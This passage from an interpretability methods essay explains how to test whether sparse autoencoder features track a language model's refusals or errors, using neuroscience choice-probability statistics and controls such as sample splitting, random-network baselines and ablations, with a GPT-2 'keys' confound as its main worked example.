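where heading is the direction of the animal's movement, and choice is +1 for "right" and −1 for "left". They then computed the partial correlation between firing and choice with heading held fixed:

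(*r*_fc − *r*_fh *r*_ch) / √((1 − *r*_fh²)(1 − *r*_ch²))

The subscripts f, c and h stand for firing, choice and heading. For the feature that responds to violence, the stratum takes the place of heading. If the feature's values are spread evenly within each range, its correlation with the stratum is 0.94, and the stratum's correlation with the choice is 0.49. The product of these two correlations, 0.46, equals the feature's correlation with the choice, so the partial correlation is zero.

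The result can be wrong if the equation misrepresents the effect of the input. If a neuron's response to heading follows a curve and the regression fits a straight line, some of the leftover variation may look like an effect of choice. Zaidel and colleagues therefore added a nonlinear term and an interaction between heading and choice, which barely changed their results. Chicharro and colleagues used a fourth-degree polynomial for the stimulus and let the effect of choice differ between groups of stimulus levels. This usually predicted held-out trials better than a single choice effect, especially for neurons whose choice effect changed sign.

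Zaidel and colleagues also found a problem with how neuroscientists decide which choice a neuron prefers. Neuroscientists usually infer the preferred direction from the neuron's responses during the task, which mix heading and choice signals. If the choice signal is stronger, it determines the apparent preference, and the choice probability is then automatically above 0.5. In a simulation of 300 neurons whose heading and choice signals were unrelated, the average choice probability was 0.63. These neurons did carry choice signals, but a researcher could wrongly conclude that neurons fire more for choices that match their preferred stimulus.

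For neurons recorded earlier, the researchers could check this against preferences measured while the monkeys looked at a fixed point without making a choice. These preferences predicted the heading signals during the task in both brain areas, for both visual and physical motion. They predicted the choice signals in only one of the four combinations of brain area and motion type.

The same ambiguity arises when an SAE feature's direction is set using plainly harmful requests that the model refuses and plainly harmless ones that it accepts. An area above 0.5 on separate borderline trials is still evidence that the feature covaries with refusal, but it does not show that the feature detects harm, because a feature that tracks only refusal would get the same direction.

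### When each prompt has only one activation vector

In monkey experiments, a stratum can be a single stimulus. This does not work for a language model's features at the end of a prompt, because they have the same value in every run. If each prompt is its own stratum, a feature's standard deviation within each stratum is zero, so the feature cannot be standardised. Every stratum area is 0.5, and a regression with a separate constant for each prompt cannot estimate the feature's effect.

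Grouping prompts with similar choice rates removes the signal along with the confound. A feature measured at the end of the prompt can at best predict that prompt's choice rate, so among prompts with exactly the same rate, every such feature has an expected area under the ROC curve of 0.5, even if it causes refusals.

Researchers should therefore use the choice rate or log-odds as the outcome and hold another property of the input fixed, such as the topic or people's ratings of how harmful the request is. Suppose a feature has a correlation of 0.5 with the log-odds of refusal, while the harmfulness rating has a correlation of 0.6 with the log-odds and 0.7 with the feature. The partial correlation between the feature and the log-odds, with the rating held fixed, is then only 0.14, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 69 prompts. If the ratings are noisy, part of this remaining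 correlation may also reflect harmfulness.

The neuroscientists' methods do apply to features that vary between runs of the same prompt, either because the researcher measures them during the answer or adds noise to the activations. Each prompt is a stratum and each run is a trial. With 70 evenly split prompts and 20 runs of each, the weighted average area has a standard error of about 0.016, compared with 0.069 for 70 single trials. A choice probability of 0.55 would be about three standard errors above one half. The smaller standard error is for the average over those 70 prompts, so a claim about other prompts must also allow for differences between prompts.

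### Choosing the window in advance

Neuroscientists use different cut-offs. *A Leaky-Integrator Model as a Control Mechanism Underlying Flexible Decision Making* excludes conditions in which monkeys made either choice on fewer than a quarter of trials. *A computational relationship between thalamic sensory neural responses and contrast perception* accepts ratios between the two choices from 0.25 to 4 (choice rates from 0.2 to 0.8) and requires ten trials of each choice at every contrast level. Zaidel and colleagues require only three trials of each choice per heading.

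The main trade-offs can be calculated before the experiment. The table assumes that choice rates are spread evenly across the window.

| Window | Information per trial | Highest pooled area for a feature of the input alone | Growth of choice probability at the edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 99% | 0.57 | 1% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 95% | 0.63 | 4% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 88% | 0.70 | 10% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 79% | 0.77 | 22% |

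The second column also gives the share of a weak effect that remains after ordinary standardising. Neither this loss nor the growth of choice probability matters much for choice rates between 0.3 and 0.7. Confounding by the input is a more serious problem with a wide window. With 200 trials at choice rates between 0.2 and 0.8, a feature that depends only on the input can have a pooled area 4.9 standard errors above one half, just past the Bonferroni threshold for 24,576 features.

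Trying several windows and reporting the most favourable one is another source of false positives. Testing one unrelated feature in three windows at the 0.05 level gives a false-positive rate of up to 14 percent, although the overlap between windows keeps it somewhat lower. Counting the prompts in each window beforehand is harmless because the count does not involve the features. The choice rates for this step should come from answers that are not used again in the test.

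The best window of choice rates depends on where the variation comes from. If features vary between runs of the same prompt, each comparison stays within one prompt, so a wide window adds no confounding by the input. The weights already reduce the influence of lopsided prompts, and a minimum of about four trials of each choice per prompt is reasonable. Shuffling within prompts does not change these counts, so the minimum does not bias the test.

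For features measured at the end of the prompt, a very narrow window of choice rates leaves too little variation in the outcome. With 20 answers per prompt and a window from 0.4 to 0.6, the estimated choice rates carry 21 percent as much information as exact rates would, compared with 73 percent for a window from 0.2 to 0.8. The wider window is better if the researcher has also decided in advance which properties of the input to hold fixed. Without such controls, a narrower window limits confounding but makes real effects harder to detect.

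## Confounds and checks for features that pass the test

A feature can pass a correctly computed test without affecting the model's decision if it marks something in the input that makes one outcome more common. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found a clear case in their GPT-2 table when they checked their strongest result.

### A feature for the word "keys"

GPT-2 had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". A program generated the 300 prompts by filling four templates with names, places and one of eight objects, such as a drink, a book or the keys. The model failed on 61 of them, and 146 of the 24,576 SAE features passed the Holm correction.

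The strongest feature, 17,491, had an average activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. Its automatically generated label is about cryptographic keys, and the feature was essentially inactive except on the 45 prompts in which somebody hands over "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of those 45 prompts and 19 of the other 255. The study averaged each feature over three tokens, which include the word "keys" when a sentence ends with "gave the keys to".

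The word alone explains the feature's association with failure. A variable that equals 1 when the prompt mentions keys and 0 otherwise has an ROC area of

½ + ½(42/61 − 3/239) = 0.838

and the feature's cross-validated area was 0.839. When Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated the search on the 255 prompts without keys, only five features passed the Holm correction. Even those five may partly reflect the objects, since failure rates for the other seven still ranged from 0 to 16 percent. Shuffling the outcomes within each object would remove that possibility.

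Copyright requests could be a similar confound in a search for refusal features, because they dominate the unstable prompts in Larsen's collection. A researcher can often spot such a confound by reading the prompts from the trials on which a significant feature is active.

### The audit's three controls

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi first thought that the word "keys" activated a concept from cryptography, which then disrupted the model's search for the right name. To test this, they removed the feature's contribution from the activations at every token and ran the 45 prompts again. If the feature were the cause, accuracy should have risen towards the 93 percent the model achieved on the other prompts. Instead it fell from 6.7 to 4.4 percent, or from three correct answers to two.

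The result rules out the simplest causal explanation. The damage could still happen at an earlier layer, or several features could carry it together, with the others being enough when one is missing.

The second control compared SAE features with the raw activations the SAE computes them from. Logistic regression with five-fold cross-validation was used to predict failure from each set of inputs.

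| Inputs to the classifier | ROC area |
|---|---|
| Feature 17,491 alone | 0.839 |
| Top 100 SAE features | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 SAE features | 0.933 |
| 768 raw activations | 0.929 |

The SAE gives its features readable labels, but it does not improve the prediction. The figure for the top 100 features may also be too high. The paper describes them as a fixed set ranked by effect size and mentions no new ranking within each fold, so the ranking apparently used all 300 trials, including those each fold held out. Correcting this would not change the conclusion, because the error could only favour the SAE features, and the raw activations and the full set of features needed no selection. Adding a classifier that takes only the prompt's words as input, like the one Arif and colleagues used, would show how much of the 0.929 comes from wording.

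For the third control, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran the search on five sets of prompts, each generated from a different random seed. The model failed on 75 to 93 percent of the "keys" prompts in every set, but feature 17,491 ranked first only in the original set. They conclude that the top feature depends on the prompt set, even though the behaviour is stable.

The features that replaced it are probably near-copies of the same signal. They were numbers 7,536 (twice), 19,149 and 10,960, which had ranked second, third and fifth in the original run. Their original effect sizes and that of the feature they replaced were all between 2.78 and 2.93 standard deviations. The three replacements were 60 to 69 times as active on failures as on successes, compared with a ratio of 55 for a variable that marks only the word "keys". If so, small differences between the sets of prompts decide which near-copy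 comes first. This would also explain why removing one of them did nothing. Removing the whole group at once would be a better test of whether the signal matters.

These seeds changed the prompts but not the SAE, which is the other source of instability. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained five SAEs on the same layer of an image model, each from a different seed. Li matched the features of each pair of SAEs by how closely their directions agreed, then compared how the model's output changed when a feature was removed and when its match was removed instead. A pair of features passed if the difference between these changes was at most half the size of the change from removing the original feature. Between 12 and 70 percent of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or when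 the second SAE had random, untrained directions. Many features therefore had no match with a similar effect in another SAE of the same layer, at least in image models, so a claim about a single feature is safer if a second SAE supports it.

### Searching within the "keys" prompts

A feature that helps explain the failures should also separate failures from successes among the "keys" prompts themselves. With 42 failures and three successes, there are 14,190 ways to choose which three prompts succeeded. The smallest possible one-sided p-value is therefore 1/14,190, or about 0.00007. The Bonferroni threshold for 24,576 features is about 35 times lower, so even a feature that separated the outcomes perfectly could not have passed.

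A shortlist of up to 709 features, each with a direction fixed in advance, would have made significance possible, but only for a feature that perfectly separated successes from failures. Collecting more prompts would also help, because 75 "keys" prompts at the same failure rate would contain about five successes, and a perfectly separating feature could then pass a search through the full set.

Once the researcher holds the object fixed, 45 of the 300 trials carry almost no information, and the evidence comes mainly from the 19 failures among the other 255.

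### Confirmation on fresh trials

The simplest way to get fresh trials for a selected feature is to split the sample. The researcher searches one half, writes down a shortlist of features and the expected direction of each one's association with the choice, and tests only those features on the other half. If the shortlist has ten features, the correction for multiple comparisons covers ten tests instead of 24,576.

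Splitting the trials reduces power because each half is less informative than the whole. A feature with a true area of 0.75 needs 167 balanced trials for 80 percent power after a Bonferroni correction over all features. If a researcher instead uses half of those trials to pick the ten strongest features and the other half to test them, the same approximation gives the feature about a 66 percent chance of making the shortlist and then about a 92 percent chance of passing, for a total of 60 percent. A shortlist of 100 raises the total to 64 percent. With only 69 trials, power is about 12 percent without splitting and 8 percent with splitting and a shortlist of ten.

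Cross-validation makes fuller use of the trials, provided that the researcher selects the feature again within each fold. With 20 refusals and 20 compliances, the best of 24,576 features unrelated to the choice has an area under the ROC curve of about 0.87. If the researcher picks that feature using all 40 trials and then cross-validates a classifier on it, the area will still be about 0.87. The classifier only has to learn whether higher values go with refusal or compliance, and the answer is the same in nearly every fold. Selecting the feature from only the training trials in each fold would give an expected area of about 0.5.

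Guo and colleagues followed the stricter procedure when they compared ways of choosing features to remove. They scored features on four fifths of the prompts, removed the chosen ones on the remaining fifth, and repeated this for all five folds. The selected features may differ between folds, so the average measures how well the selection method works. A claim about a particular feature needs separate support, such as its selection in every fold and a test on new prompts.

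Fresh trials must also differ from those used to select the features. Guo and colleagues split their 8,828 prompts at random, then found and removed ten prompts in the evaluation set that had exact duplicates in the selection set. Prompts that share a template or differ only in one name can leak information in the same way, so it is safer to keep each such group on one side of the split.

A random split would not have exposed the "keys" feature, because each half of the 300 prompts would contain 22 or 23 sentences about keys, nearly all of them failures, and the feature would pass in both. The five runs with new seeds show this, since a feature of the same kind ranked first in each. A split protects against chance findings, but finding a confound requires new trials that break the link between the suspected property and the outcome. These could use a list of objects without keys, or refused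 and accepted requests on the same topic.

### A replication that failed in neuroscience

In earlier neuroscience studies, sensitive neurons tended to have higher choice probabilities, which suggests choosing features that respond strongly to clear inputs. Lange, Gómez-Laberge and colleagues (2023) tried to replicate and extend those results in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and mostly could not (*Weak evidence for neural correlates of task-switching in macaque V1*).

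Two monkeys looked at noisy patterns of stripes. In one task they reported whether the stripes were mainly horizontal or vertical, and in the other which of two diagonals the stripes mainly followed. The researchers recorded from a grid of 96 electrodes in each animal. They computed each electrode's choice probability from trials with weak signals, after subtracting the average response to each signal level. They then compared it with the electrode's sensitivity to the stripes.

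The recorded neurons responded well to the stripes, and together they carried enough information to account for the monkeys' accuracy. But one monkey had few significant choice probabilities. In the other, nearly all the significant ones had the same sign, whichever orientation the neurons preferred. This suggests that the overall activity of part of the population varied with the choice. The expected link between sensitivity and choice probability was a weak trend in one condition and almost absent otherwise, even though Lange and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests.

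Several results that seemed significant in their first analyses vanished once a regression model accounted for similarities between measurements. The same electrodes recorded on many days, so measurements from one electrode resembled one another, as did measurements from different electrodes on the same day. In a study of language models, repeated answers to one prompt can likewise make results seem significant when they aren't.

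Lange and colleagues point out that their study was not an exact replication and does not cast doubt on the earlier data. Their stripes covered a larger area than those in the most similar experiment, which may have suppressed the neurons' responses. Their animals also switched tasks from one trial to the next and had less practice than the monkeys in earlier studies, some of which had trained for more than a year. A later survey by Pletenev and colleagues did find the link across 59 studies, so the link seems real on average, but a single experiment may not show it. A researcher who shortlists SAE features by their response to plainly harmful requests should therefore expect to miss some features that covary with refusal, and should not conclude that no such features exist if the shortlist contains none.

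### Random networks as a control

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" spots in its brain because they had not corrected for running thousands of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a version of the problem that this correction does not solve. An analysis can find an effect far larger than chance in a neural network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

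To test for this, the paper proposes repeating the entire analysis on many copies of the network, each with new random weights. The p-value is calculated as in a permutation test, with random networks in place of shuffled choices, so twenty random networks are enough to make a p-value below 0.05 possible.

In one experiment, linear classifiers predicted from the activations of the language model BERT whether a film review was positive or negative. Every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomly weighted copies. This is because a random network still turns different words into different activations, which a classifier can use to detect words such as "awful". In a second experiment, which predicted the part of speech of each word, only the middle layers did better than the random copies.

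Information may still be present when a trained network does not outperform a random one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that much of it is already in the representations of individual words, and that the control measures what the trained layers add. A third experiment illustrates this by predicting the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, on their names. The initial word representations explained about 45 percent of the variation. Random layers lowered this to about 38 percent by the end of the network, while trained layers raised it slightly, so the trained model was clearly ahead by the last layers.

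For a choice-covariation test, the researcher would record the trained model's choices, feed the same prompts to a randomly weighted copy, and test the copy's features against the recorded choices. The random copy would probably have "keys" features too, and they would covary with GPT-2's failures as the trained model's features did. Because the copy did not produce those failures, this result would show that the wording of the prompts is enough to explain the association.

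The procedure is harder to apply to SAE features because each random network needs its own SAE, so an individual feature such as 17,491 has no counterpart in the random networks. The comparison therefore has to use a summary of the whole search, such as the largest standardised ROC area or the number of features past a threshold. Work that the paper cites reports that SAEs trained on random networks also find features that look interpretable, so a plausible label is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned.

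The paper also lists controls that take less compute. Re-randomising a single block of layers tests whether that block matters. Randomly rotating the activations before measuring individual directions tests whether the chosen directions are special or any would do. Shuffling the labels gives the ordinary permutation test, which checks whether chance could explain a result but not whether wording could, so it cannot replace the random-network control.

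### Covariation and the effect of an intervention

None of these checks shows that a feature influences the choice. For that, the researcher has to change the feature and see whether the output changes. Guo and colleagues asked how well covariation predicts the effect of such a change. They used one SAE for each of four language models and tested eleven kinds of task, such as naming capitals and adding numbers.

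They first removed single features and recorded how the log-probability of the correct answer changed. Then they compared two predictions of that change. One relies on covariation. It takes the slope of the log-probability on the feature's score at the last token, estimated across similar prompts, and multiplies it by the change in the feature at that token. The other uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the log-probability *F* would change with each activation. If *z*ₜ is the feature's activity at token *t* and *d* is the direction that it adds to the activations, the predicted change is

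−Σ *z*ₜ (*d* · ∇ₜ*F*)

where ∇ₜ*F* is the gradient at token *t* and the sum runs over the tokens. A single backward pass through the model for each prompt provides the gradients for every feature at once.

| Model | Gradient prediction has the right sign | Covariation prediction has the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% |

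The scores in the last column are worse than guessing largely because a prediction of exactly zero counts as wrong. The covariation method reads only the last token, so it predicts zero whenever the feature is inactive there. A separate breakdown by Guo and colleagues averages over prompts and compares the covariation prediction with the gradient prediction. Where neither was close to zero, the two had the same sign for 217 of 331 combinations of feature and task. So when covariation makes a prediction at all, it gets the direction right about two thirds of the time, which is better than chance but a poor basis for deciding which features to change.

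Covariation also exaggerates the size of effects. When the researchers selected features by covariation and increased them slightly at the last token, the gradient effect was typically only 3 to 5 percent of the effect predicted from the slope.

Suppose two features always have the same value on natural prompts, and the output depends only on the second. The first then covaries perfectly with the output, but changing it alone does nothing. No amount of data from natural prompts can show which one the output depends on, because the two never differ. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that two models can agree on every observed prompt and still respond differently to an edit that moves the activations in a direction no prompt does. Having few trials makes this worse, because forty borderline prompts can differ from one another along at most 39 directions, while the activations of GPT-2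 small at a single token have 768 dimensions.

In one of their examples, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that ranked first by an observational measure changed this to 0.353. Removing the feature that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this edit was only a quarter as large as the first. The researchers chose the example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but isn't evidence of how common it is.

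#### When removing a feature changes nothing

Ablation can miss a real cause. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two internal variables, A and B, both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either variable is 1. Removing either variable alone doesn't change the output, because the other still copies the input. But setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which reveals A's influence.

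The GPT-2 audit tested its top feature only by removing it. It could also have added the feature to prompts about drinks or books to see whether the model began to fail. That test would need its own control, because a large enough edit in any direction can disrupt a model. Adding an unrelated feature at the same strength would show how much disruption to expect.

The gradient prediction also holds only over a limited range of changes to a feature. When Guo and colleagues increased features by as much as their highest observed activation, the prediction still had the right sign for at least 93 percent of them. At five times that amount, it was off by more than half its own size for most of the features they had selected by covariation. The prediction is suited to a first screening of many features, after which the researcher can run the actual intervention on the best ones.

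Interventions also ease the shortage of borderline trials. If the outcome is the log-odds of refusing, the researcher can run each prompt with and without the feature and calculate the difference without sampling any answers. Both runs use the same prompt, so its topic and wording cannot produce a spurious effect. Seventy borderline prompts give 70 differences. The effect may still not be similar on other prompts, and there is little evidence about a feature that is inactive on most of the 70.

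#### Covariation as a shortlist

Guo and colleagues accept that covariation statistics "remain useful for finding candidate features". Removing each of 24,576 features on 69 prompts would take about 1.7 million model runs, whereas removing each of a shortlist of 100 would take 6,900. Covariation statistics require only activations the researcher has already recorded.

Gradients weaken this argument, because 69 backward passes cover every feature and come closer to the real effects. But a gradient needs an outcome that changes smoothly with the activations, such as the log-probability of a known answer. If the outcome is instead a judge's label of a long response as a refusal, no such quantity is directly available, so covariation with the label may be the only practical way to begin.

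The order of features within the shortlist is a poor guide to which one has the largest effect. In 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked whether the top feature on a covariation-based shortlist also had the largest effect when they increased each feature slightly. It did in four cases, and a random pick would have done so in about three. Ranking the same features by gradient identified the one with the largest effect in all 28 cases, but in only 16 when the increase equalled the feature's highest observed activation.
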